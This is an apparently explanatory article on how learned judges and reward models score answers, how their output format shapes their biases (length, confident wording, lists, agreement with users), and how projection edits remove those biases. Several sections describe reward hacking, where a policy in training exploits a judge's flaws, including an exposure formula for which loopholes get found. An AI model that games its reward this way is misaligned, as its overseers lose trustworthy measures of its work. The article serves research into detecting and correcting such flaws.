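# How a learned judge's output format changes what it can be exploited on

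## The three ways a learned judge can report its judgment

A learned judge is a language model that rates or compares the answers of other models. A language model processes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and, at each step, computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers turn such a model into a judge by training it on answers that people have marked, or by prompting it to pick the better answer. Researchers also call these judges reward models, verifiers and "LLM judges", and use the names loosely.

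Judges do work that would otherwise take many human readers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that select training data, supply the reward during training, or pick the best of several answers to a user's question. Leaderboards such as Arena-Hard rank models by a judge's comparisons. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) describes batches of thousands of calls, so the price of each judgment matters in practice.

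Most of the trouble comes from reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A simple program can score some tasks, for instance by running a piece of code. No such program can mark an essay, and people are too slow to mark millions of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem by training a second network to do the scoring. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of agents playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots. The network learned to predict their choices, and the agents trained on its predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and the network supplied the reward for all of them.

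### How reward hacking arises

The learned reward only approximates what the developers want, and training exploits its errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses r* for what the developers want and r̃ for the reward that the policy receives. Reward hacking happens when training moves the policy towards answers with a high r̃ while r* gets worse. The policy need not intend this. Suppose a judge scores padded answers slightly too high. Training makes padding more common, the next batch contains more padded answers to reward, and the cycle repeats until the policy writes answers unlike anything in the judge's training data, where the judge's scores are least reliable.

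*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained several policies against one judge of summaries, with different amounts of training, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. Harder training made them worse, although the judge's scores predicted further gains, and eventually those scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The reward included a penalty, β·log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], which grows as the policy π favours answers that the original model π₀ would rarely have written. This penalty keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the judge was trained on, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors.

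Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to compression: a judge reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same reward. The usual training algorithms take in a number whatever the judge's output format, and the policy never reads the judge's explanation. So although a paragraph can hold distinctions that a number can't, writing one can protect against reward hacking only if it changes the verdict that follows.

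### A score from a trained head

All three formats are illustrated below with the same question, which asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 09:40 and arrives at 11:15. The short answer, "1 hour 35 minutes", is correct. The long answer has headings and three confidently worded paragraphs. It subtracts 940 from 1115 as if clock times were ordinary numbers, gets 175, treats this as 1 hour 75 minutes, and concludes "2 hours 15 minutes". The judges' outputs below are invented.

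As a language model reads a text, it builds a long list of numbers at each token, the hidden state, which carries what the model has extracted from the text so far. Normally a final layer turns the last hidden state h into probabilities for the next token. A scalar-head judge has a different final layer, which returns one number:

r = w·h + b

The layer multiplies each entry of h by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Stiennon and colleagues started this layer from random weights and trained it, with the rest of the model, on pairs of summaries in which a person had chosen the better one. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from paired comparisons:

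P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Christiano and colleagues compare the judge's scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r_preferred − r_other), which is small when the judge already scores the preferred answer well above the other.

Suppose the short correct answer scores 0.8 and the long wrong one scores 1.1. The judge then gives the correct answer a σ(0.8 − 1.1) = 43% chance of being preferred. If the person chose the long answer, the loss on this pair is 0.55. If they chose the short one, the loss is 0.85, and training on the pair raises the short answer's score relative to the long one's.

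This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, and the constant b cancels out, so a score of 1.1 means nothing by itself. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes another way to train the same layer, which is to label single answers right or wrong and fit σ(r) to the labels. The output σ(r) then estimates the chance that an answer is correct, so it can be interpreted without comparing it to another answer's score.

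GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, draws several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. With just these two answers, the mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the correct answer gets −1 and the wrong one gets +1. This trains the policy toward the wrong answer. The result would be the same if the two scores differed by 3 instead of 0.3. Real groups are larger, often eight answers, but a slight bias in the judge can still have a strong effect on the policy.

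### The probability of a verdict

A token-probability judge keeps the model's normal final layer. The prompt contains the question, the answer and a line such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token:

score = P("Yes" | question, answer)

This form comes from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), which used ordinary fine-tuning to train a language model to continue correct solutions with "Yes" and wrong ones with "No". The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes", not the word it would print. For the train question, such a judge might give the short answer 0.62 and the long one 0.71. Printed verdicts would hide that difference because both would be "Yes".

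The same trick works with marks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked judges for a whole number from 0 to 9 and rewarded the policy with the expected score:

s = Σ x·p(x)

Here x runs over the allowed marks and p(x) is the probability of each, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a judge gives marks 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the short answer, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for the long one. The most likely mark is 4 for both answers, so they tie, but their expected scores are 4.1 and 4.3.

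The expected score usually matches human preferences better than the most likely mark does. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two in 120 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, and the expected score agreed with human preferences more often in 92 of them. Much of the difference came from ties. When the judges rated answers one at a time on a nine-point scale, the most likely mark was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Ties also matter in training, because a group of answers with equal scores gives GRPO no training signal.

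Scalar heads and token probabilities are mathematically similar. The model's normal final layer also computes weighted sums of h, one sum z for each token in the vocabulary. If only "Yes" and "No" count, the probability of "Yes" equals σ(z_Yes − z_No), which is a scalar head whose weights are the difference between two rows of the vocabulary layer. A new head starts with random weights, while the weights for "Yes" and "No" already reflect what the model learned about those words in pretraining. Pan and colleagues argue that fitting a new head can distort what the model already knows and make it perform worse on unfamiliar text. That is a reason to expect the two formats to differ in robustness, though the formula alone doesn't guarantee it.

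### An explanation and then a verdict

A written-verdict judge first samples an explanation, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and then produces a verdict conditioned on that explanation. For the train question, one run might read, "From 09:40 to 10:40 is one hour, and from 10:40 to 11:15 is 35 minutes. The second answer treats clock times as decimals. Verdict: first answer." Another run might read, "Both answers address the question. The second shows its working and is easier to follow. Verdict: second answer."

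Each verdict follows almost inevitably from the text before it. The randomness sits in the explanation. Over all possible explanations e,

P(verdict) = Σ P(e)·P(verdict | e)

where every probability also depends on the question and the answers. If seven explanations in ten do the subtraction, the judge picks the correct answer about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues exploit this by sampling K explanations, reading the probability of "Yes" after each one and taking the average, usually with K = 32. A scalar head returns the same number every time, so running it again adds nothing.

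Their best-known example is a word problem about streaming services. Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for the bundle, and the solution under review overlooked the word "each". A scalar-head verifier scored it 0.999. The verifier that wrote out its checks calculated that the two services cost $20 before the discount, marked the step as wrong, and gave an average score of 0.0015. On a harder problem with an algebra slip, the same two verifiers gave 0.827 and 0.438, a much smaller gap. Both examples were chosen to illustrate the mechanism, so the overall results are better evidence: using the explaining verifier to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Arithmetic is a favourable case, though, because each step has a right answer that the verifier can recompute in its explanation. It's much less clear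 what a verifier could recompute when judging a poem.

Training still requires turning the written verdict into a number. In the rubric-based set-up that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge outputs "True" or "False" for each criterion, and the policy receives that criterion's weight if the output is "True". *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a finer-grained method, in which the judge writes an explanation before its verdict and the reward is the log-probability of the verdict token. This still counts as a written-verdict judge because the probability depends on the explanation.

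Explanations make a judge more expensive to run. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that current LLM judges wrote 90 to 540 tokens per comparison. At the median, these judges cost 37 times as much as typed decision models, which arrived in 2026 and return a probability for each allowed option without writing any text.

### How the formats developed

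The scalar head came first. Christiano's team had learned rewards for games and simulated robots, and Stiennon's team applied the method to large language models in 2020. By 2023 researchers were prompting general-purpose models to act as judges. In August 2024, *Generative Verifiers* proposed treating verification as next-token prediction, which gave the "Yes" score its standard form and covered both direct and explained verdicts with one method. Pan and colleagues cite work from 2023 that already used the probabilities of such tokens to reward single steps of a solution. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces how developers went from writing prompts to fine-tuning judges and then, in 2025, to training them by reinforcement learning. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early judge trained this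 way. The judge writes its own principles for a question, then critiques each answer and marks it from 1 to 10. When it compares several answers, it earns +1 if the actually best one gets the top mark and −1 otherwise.

### One answer at a time, or two together

A pointwise judge rates one answer at a time, while a pairwise judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Token-probability and written-verdict judges can work either way, but scalar heads are nearly always pointwise. Bradley–Terry training makes this easy to miss because the loss compares two scores, even though the model reads each answer separately.

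A judge can favour an answer for its position only if it reads more than one answer at a time. Lukassen and colleagues left reward models, which read answers singly, out of their bias tests because five of the nine biases they study involve the order of the answers or refer to an answer by its label. Position can sway a judge that reads answers together, whatever form its marks take. The judge that Liu and Wang's team built gives every answer its own mark but reads several at once, so the team shuffles the order before each sample.

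Suppose a pairwise judge sees the long wrong answer first and gives it a 0.70 probability of being better. When the order is swapped, the judge gives the short answer, now first, a probability of 0.55, so its verdict depends on the order. The short answer's probability is 0.30 in one order and 0.55 in the other, and averaging them to 0.425 removes the effect of position. Averaging doesn't correct the judge's other errors, and here the judge still prefers the wrong answer. It also doubles the number of judgments, which is already high when pairwise judging is used in training. A group of eight answers needs eight pointwise judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 in both orders.

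### Calibration

A judge is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A token-probability judge gives a probability directly, and a scalar head gives one for each pair through σ(r₁ − r₂). A written-verdict judge has to state a probability in words, or someone has to read it from the verdict token or estimate it by counting verdicts over repeated runs. These three methods can give different probabilities.

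The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Lukassen and colleagues sort pairwise verdicts by confidence into ten equal bins between 0.5 and 1, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|acc_b − conf_b|

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. It gives 50 of them with confidence 0.98 and gets 44 right, an accuracy of 0.88. It gives the other 50 with confidence 0.68 and gets 39 right, an accuracy of 0.78. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in each bin, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. Comparing only the overall averages would miss this error. Average confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.83, because overconfidence in the first bin cancels underconfidence in the second.

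Subramanian measured calibration errors from 0.038 to 0.087 for four judges built on general language models. Lukassen and colleagues tested a typed decision model with an error of 0.25, which was 90% sure on average and right 67% of the time. A low error doesn't make a judge useful, because a judge that flips a coin on every balanced pair and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### Static tests and training against the judge

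Most of what researchers know about judges comes from static tests, in which they take a fixed set of answers, change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order or the amount of padding, and count how many verdicts change. In the other kind of test, they train a policy against the judge and check the results with a measure that isn't part of the reward, such as human readers, a rule-based answer checker or a stronger judge. This takes far more resources, but it is the only direct way to see reward hacking.

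A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to how policies trained against it turn out. Liu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned some judges to give a score directly and others to reason first, then compared all of them with a stronger judge on a fixed set of answers. Fine-tuning brought the two groups much closer in accuracy. Policies trained against them still turned out very differently, which was hard to predict from the accuracy scores.

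Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain one source of such surprises. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the answer that triggers it. They therefore multiply two rates: how often the starting policy produces a given kind of bad answer, and the judge's false-positive rate for it, the share of such wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct. With N answers per training step, the product gives the expected number of rewarded bad answers:

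exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate

If the policy samples 256 answers per step, a trick that it tries once in a thousand answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.2 rewards per step. A trick that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts only 60% of the time earns about 3. A static test would rank the first as the worse flaw, even though training rewards the second far more often. Lyu and colleagues cite a real case from earlier work, in which one verifier failed static probes at high rates but was not exploited during training, while a more accurate verifier fine-tuned from it was.

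## What sways a judge that outputs a single score

A scalar-head judge turns its hidden state h into a score with one weighted sum, r = w·h + b. The hidden state reflects much more than whether an answer is correct, including how long the answer is, how sure it sounds and whether it has bullet points. Each of these raises the score if w gives it positive weight.

Training tends to point them that way. For a pair of answers, one step of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss changes the weights by

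Δw = η(1 − P)Δh

where η is the step size, P is the probability that the judge already gave to the preferred answer, and Δh is the hidden state of the preferred answer minus that of the other one. The step adds a piece of the whole difference between the two answers. If the preferred answer was both correct and longer, the weights move towards correctness and length together, because the label doesn't separate them. Over many pairs, a feature that is equally common in preferred and rejected answers roughly cancels out, while a feature that is more common in preferred answers accumulates.

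Suppose the hidden state in the train question had only two entries, one for sound arithmetic with a weight of 0.6 and one for polish with a weight of 0.5, and that b = 0. The short correct answer, with entries 1.0 and 0.4, scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The long wrong answer, with entries 0.5 and 1.6, scores 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. The wrong answer scores higher because of its polish, but a developer who sees only the two totals can't tell that. Real hidden states have thousands of unlabeled entries. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the problem to these dense hidden states and propose a judge that adds up a small number of non-negative factors instead.

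Real training data favour some surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, a common training set for open scalar judges. Annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The team then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness) and compared people's choices with those of judges trained on this collection. On average, the exaggerated features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with those of a strong scalar judge (+0.36).

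### Five judges, old and new

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed tests of scalar judges. It covers five judges, one of which dates from 2023 and is built on DeBERTa, a small, older type of language model. The other four are recent and score near the top of public rankings. Three of them are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training method but start from different base models. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). Most of the test questions have known answers, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to university-level exams (MMLU), so the researchers could check whether a judge scored the correct answer above a wrong one.

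| Judge | Correct answer beats wrong one | Padded correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with the user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
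| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The first two columns of figures cover arithmetic only, and the other two combine several benchmarks.

### Length

Length was the first of these biases to attract much attention. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues documented the bias in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), and developers have since tried to remove it by filtering training data, changing the reward head or subtracting a length penalty.

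To see what remains, Fein and colleagues collected a correct solution (171 words on average) and a wrong one (184 words) to each arithmetic problem. They asked a language model to pad the correct solutions, which raised their average length to 477 words. Padding doesn't change the final answer, so an unbiased judge should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one as often after padding as before.

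The DeBERTa judge performed at chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but it chose the correct one 84% of the time once that solution was padded, because it was rewarding the padding. All four newer judges lost between 7.5 and 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution was padded. The AllenAI judge fell from 81% to 56%, so it often preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues trace this to training data that developers had curated to remove a bias toward long answers, and the curation seems to have produced the opposite bias.

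On RewardBench2, a broad benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning prompts, all five judges still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. Longer answers may deserve some of that advantage, so a controlled test is more informative. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started from pairs in which people had marked one answer as better. A language model then rewrote both answers, weakening a given cue in the better one and strengthening it in the worse one, and a stronger model discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. The team counted how many of a judge's previously correct verdicts became wrong.

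Length overturned between 12.5% and 38.2% of correct verdicts across seven scalar judges. The most affected was the AllenAI model that penalised padding in arithmetic. Padded arithmetic and long chat answers presumably move the hidden state in different directions, so the weights can reward one and penalise the other. A uniform length penalty would therefore make this judge better on some prompts and worse on others.

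### Confident and hedged wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues reported in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models favour answers that state high confidence. Fein and colleagues ran a simpler test, comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A good judge should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last.

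Adding the hedge to the correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On arithmetic, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one in only 26.5% of cases. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of cases. DeBERTa lost the least accuracy, but its accuracy on arithmetic was already close to chance. The one clear exception was the AllenAI judge on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

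Skywork-Llama-8B scores direct answers above hedged ones almost as often when it can't recognise the correct answer as when it can. On exam questions it could judge correctly when the answers had no hedges, it scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time. On questions it got wrong, the figure was 98.6%.

Professional caveats are a harder case, because removing them can make an answer worse. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built RewardHackBench in *HARVE*, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one. For 784 of the pairs, two attorneys prepared questions and sound answers about law, policy and compliance. A language model then added one flaw to each answer while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark of answers that look good but miss the instruction.

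Across all test pairs, eight scalar judges preferred the sound answer 68% to 84% of the time. Two did worse than the 50% expected from random choice in the "hedge stripping" category, where the flawed answer is the sound one without its appropriate caveats. They chose the sound answer 21% and 40% of the time, while the other six chose it 57% to 77% of the time. Fake authority also swayed some judges. In one category that tests it, the smallest judge chose the sound answer 34% of the time and the largest 98%. But larger judges did not always score higher overall. One with 3 billion parameters averaged 83%, while one with 20 billion averaged 80%.

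Skywork-Qwen-0.6B appears in both studies. A hedge reduced its accuracy more than that of any other judge Fein and colleagues tested, yet it preferred the legal answer with its caveats 71% of the time. This judge probably treats a blanket "I'm not entirely sure" and a specific legal qualification as different features, so a result about one kind of hedge shouldn't be generalized to all cautious language.

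Zhou and colleagues tested tone more broadly. Assertive wording overturned 6% to 28% of correct verdicts, and cheerful or otherwise emotional wording overturned 5% to 15%. Some of these reversals reflect ordinary instability. Across all the cues tested, the rewriting turned 288 of the best Llama-based Skywork judge's verdicts from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right. A steady bias towards the cue would have produced a more lopsided split, which weaker judges did show.

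### Lists, bold text and emojis

For six of the seven scalar judges that Zhou and colleagues tested, formatting overturned more correct verdicts than length did. Moving attractive formatting from the better answer to the worse one changed between 20% and 50% of correct verdicts.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their four scalar judges disagreed with the majority of people on about 15% of pairs that differed in list formatting, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. This seems milder than what Zhou and colleagues found, but the two results are consistent because people like lists too. When two answers have the same content, a judge that prefers the list is copying human taste. That preference becomes a problem when the worse answer has the list, and Zhou and colleagues built their pairs to create this conflict.

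A scalar judge can learn a formatting preference from very little data. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reported that top-ranked reward models favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that less than 1% of biased training data could inject a strong bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a similar experiment. Its training set included pairs of answers that were identical except for formatting, in which the version in bold (0.7% of the data) or in list form (1.4%) was wrongly labelled as better. The resulting scalar judge preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. The experimenters planted these biases, so the figures measure how easily a scalar judge picks up a formatting preference, not how strong the preference is in released judges.

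*SteerRM* (2026) provides some evidence about where reward models' preference for formatting is located. It identifies features in the early layers that respond to formatting marks, such as the double asterisks that produce bold text. These features transfer well between models, although the models differ in how heavily they rely on them.

There is less evidence on individual kinds of formatting. Zhou and colleagues treat attractive layout as one cue, and Bharadwaj and colleagues test only lists. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) selected real pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer and that answer had no more formatting than the other. Five scalar judges agreed with people on only 33% of these pairs, but the test combines length with formatting. It also selects cases where people went against their usual preferences, so even a judge that matched average human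 preferences might do badly. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers separately. The evidence is weakest for emojis, which the 2024 study names but the newer tests by Zhou, Bharadwaj and Liu's teams don't isolate.

### Options, suggestions and familiar styles

The order of options can matter even for a judge that reads one answer at a time, if the question lists several options. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A and D in multiple-choice questions and reported that accuracy deviated by 2% to 28% across positions. DeBERTa was the most extreme and strongly favoured the last option, while the newer judges tended to favour the first option over the last. The effect was largest in arithmetic and almost disappeared for some newer judges on exam questions.

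The user's opinion had a stronger effect on the newer judges. The team took questions for which a judge already ranked the correct answer first, then added a line to the user's message suggesting an answer. This selection excludes cases where a judge doesn't know the answer and might reasonably defer to the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the judges sided with it in 24% to 63% of cases. The AllenAI judge did so 58% of the time, nearly as often as the much older DeBERTa.

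Statements about the writer's identity can also change a score. When Zhou and colleagues put a phrase such as "I am a woman" at the start of the better answer, 15% to 35% of correct verdicts flipped. Phrases about race flipped 18% to 55%. Some of these flips may be a reasonable response to an irrelevant opening sentence rather than prejudice.

The last bias that Fein and colleagues looked for is a taste for the style of particular language models. They measured how typical an answer is of a model m by its log-probability per byte:

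s_m = log P_m(answer | prompt) / bytes

Some answers are predictable to every model, so the team subtracted the median value for the other models in a panel of ten. The difference shows whether the text is unusually typical of m. The team used the likelihood only to measure style, and the reward still comes from the judge.

The rank correlation between this measure and the reward had an average size of only about 0.1 across the panel, but some individual correlations were larger. All five judges gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The judges may be rewarding a familiar dialect, but the test is correlational, and good answers may also be more predictable to Qwen2.5-7B than to the other models.

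### Removing a bias by projection

The linear head that lets surface features into the score also makes some of them easy to remove. Fein and colleagues start with examples that have a feature and matched examples that lack it, such as padded and concise solutions to the same problems. They average the hidden states of each group and take the normalised difference:

p = (mean h₊ − mean h₋) / ‖mean h₊ − mean h₋‖

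The vector p is an estimate of the direction in which the feature moves the hidden state. They then subtract the part of each hidden state that lies along it:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, this removes the whole component. The operation is called null-space projection, and it leaves everything at right angles to p unchanged. If the head is linear, the same repair can go into the weights instead:

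w′ = w − α(w·p)p

In the two-entry example, polish is the second entry, so p = (0, 1). Projecting it out reduces the short correct answer's score from 0.8 to 0.6 and the long wrong answer's from 1.1 to 0.3, so the correct answer now ranks higher. The projection removes only polish because polish and arithmetic occupy separate entries. If p also contained some of the arithmetic, the projection would remove that too.

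When applied to length, projection raised the AllenAI judge's accuracy on padded correct solutions from 56% to 76% and left its accuracy on concise ones at about 82%. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded solutions fell from 84% to 47%. The lower figure better reflects DeBERTa's ability, because it had been guessing, and removing a misleading feature doesn't enable a judge to check arithmetic.

The repair for hedging worked even better. It cut the average loss of accuracy from a hedge from 22.6 points to almost nothing, and the judges mostly still preferred direct answers on questions they could judge correctly. The repair for option position had mixed results. In arithmetic, DeBERTa's standard deviation across option positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6. Applying the length, hedging and position repairs together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2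 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Fully removing the confidence directions isn't always best, because it can also remove useful information. In another test, the team attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and measured how a judge's preference for higher confidence correlated with its ability to judge the question correctly. Projecting out the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Half-strength removal left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged.

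Projection was less successful at correcting the bias toward agreeing with the user, because it reduced helpful agreement along with harmful agreement. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it reduced the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B gave in to wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. It also reduced the rate at which correct suggestions helped on questions the judge had got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Fein and colleagues found a likely reason by training simple classifiers on the judges' hidden states. In most judges, the classifiers could separate padded from concise answers almost perfectly, but they struggled to separate agreement with a correct suggestion from agreement with a wrong one. If both kinds of agreement look alike in the hidden state, projection cannot remove only the harmful kind.

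Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular models' styles as resistant, but their evidence is weaker because they never ran the repair on it. Instead, they removed one direction and tested whether a classifier could still detect the style, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Detection fell from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, as low as for length after the same treatment. Style may be hard to remove without damaging the score, but this test doesn't establish that.

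In a more practical test, each judge chose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. On arithmetic, the length repair raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and no newer judge's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. On open-ended prompts, four of the five judges chose better answers after the repair, according to a comparison that adjusts for length. The AllenAI judge chose worse ones, which won only 46% of comparisons. The open-ended prompts also required a new estimate of the length direction, so a repair built on arithmetic may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

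### Removing several biases at once

Liu, Bo and colleagues extend the method to several directions. For each category in which a judge does badly, their method, HARVE, keeps only the training pairs that fooled the judge. It averages the difference between the flawed and sound answers' hidden states, and then removes all the resulting directions from the head:

w′ = w − αPw

Here P projects onto the space that these directions span. Across eight judges, the edit raised the share of correct choices in the targeted categories by 21.1 points on average, while results in the other categories changed by between −1.9 and +4.4 points. The directions captured more than length or polish. Removing a general style direction, estimated from the longest and shortest sound answers, changed the targeted results by −0.8 points on average, while removing the full directions raised them by 16.7 points in the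 same comparison.

HARVE needs examples of each flaw in advance. Liu, Miao and colleagues instead prepare a bank of edits to the judge for features such as length, confidence and emoji use, and pick the ones that most affect the scores on a new set of answers. On pairs where people had preferred the shorter, plainer answer, this raised the judges' average agreement with people from 33%, well below chance, to 51%, about the level of chance.

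All of these repairs require access to the judge's hidden states and weights, so someone who can only query the judge and read its score can't use them. They also target features that somebody has thought to look for. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting one feature can shift training pressure onto another. For example, a length penalty made a policy's answers shorter but also more confident and less accurate. The paper also proves that no score computed only on a fixed set of answers can distinguish this outcome from a successful repair, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

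## What sways a judge that returns the probability of a verdict

A judge that answers "Yes" or "No" looks very different from one that returns a bare number, but the two calculations are nearly the same. The model's normal final layer also applies weights w_v to the hidden state h, which gives one sum, called a logit, for each token v in the vocabulary:

z_v = w_v·h

The model then converts the logits into probabilities:

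P(v) = e^(z_v) / Σ e^(z_u)

The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. It is the same for "Yes" and "No", so dividing one probability by the other cancels it, and taking the logarithm leaves

log[P(Yes) / P(No)] = z_Yes − z_No = (w_Yes − w_No)·h

This is a scalar head whose weights are w_Yes − w_No. In the train example, the judge gave "Yes" a probability of 0.62 for the short correct answer and 0.71 for the long wrong one. If "No" has the remaining probability, the logit gaps are 0.49 and 0.90. The wrong answer leads by 0.41 because of features in the judge's hidden state for that answer that point along w_Yes − w_No. The output doesn't show whether those features represent sound arithmetic or polish.

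Other tokens can slightly distort P(Yes). If the model assigns 10% of its probability to openings such as "The", P(Yes) drops by a tenth even though the ratio of "Yes" to "No" hasn't changed. Rescaling P(Yes) and P(No) to sum to one removes the problem.

The two formats differ in where their weights come from, which is pretraining for w_Yes and w_No, and in what the model reads. A Yes/No judge's prompt states the question, and the model reads it before computing h, so a developer can switch from "Is the answer correct?" to "Is the answer polite?" without retraining. But h also depends on the rest of the prompt, including the options' names and order, and each of these can sway the score.

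### Three ways to score the same answers

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained scalar heads and Yes/No judges on the same pairs of answers, starting from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They also trained a third kind of judge, the implicit reward model, which asks no question at all. It scores an answer y to a prompt x by how much more likely the model has become to write that answer:

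r = β·log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the trained model, π₀ is the model before training, and β is a constant. A model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferences without a separate judge, can be used as an implicit reward model in this way. Its score is computed from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, while a Yes/No judge uses only the probability of the verdict.

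The table shows how often each kind of judge ranked the better answer first, averaged over the six models.

| Training data | Test | Scalar head | Probability of "Yes" | Likelihood of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat answers | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths answers | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
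| Maths | Maths answers worded differently | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

The scalar heads and the Yes/No judges were within four points of each other in four of the six rows. The scalar head led by seven points in one of the remaining rows, and the Yes/No judge led by about six in the other. This weakly supports the idea that weights from pretraining make a judge more robust on unfamiliar text. The comparison is also imperfect because the Yes/No judges were trained on single labels and the scalar heads on pairs.

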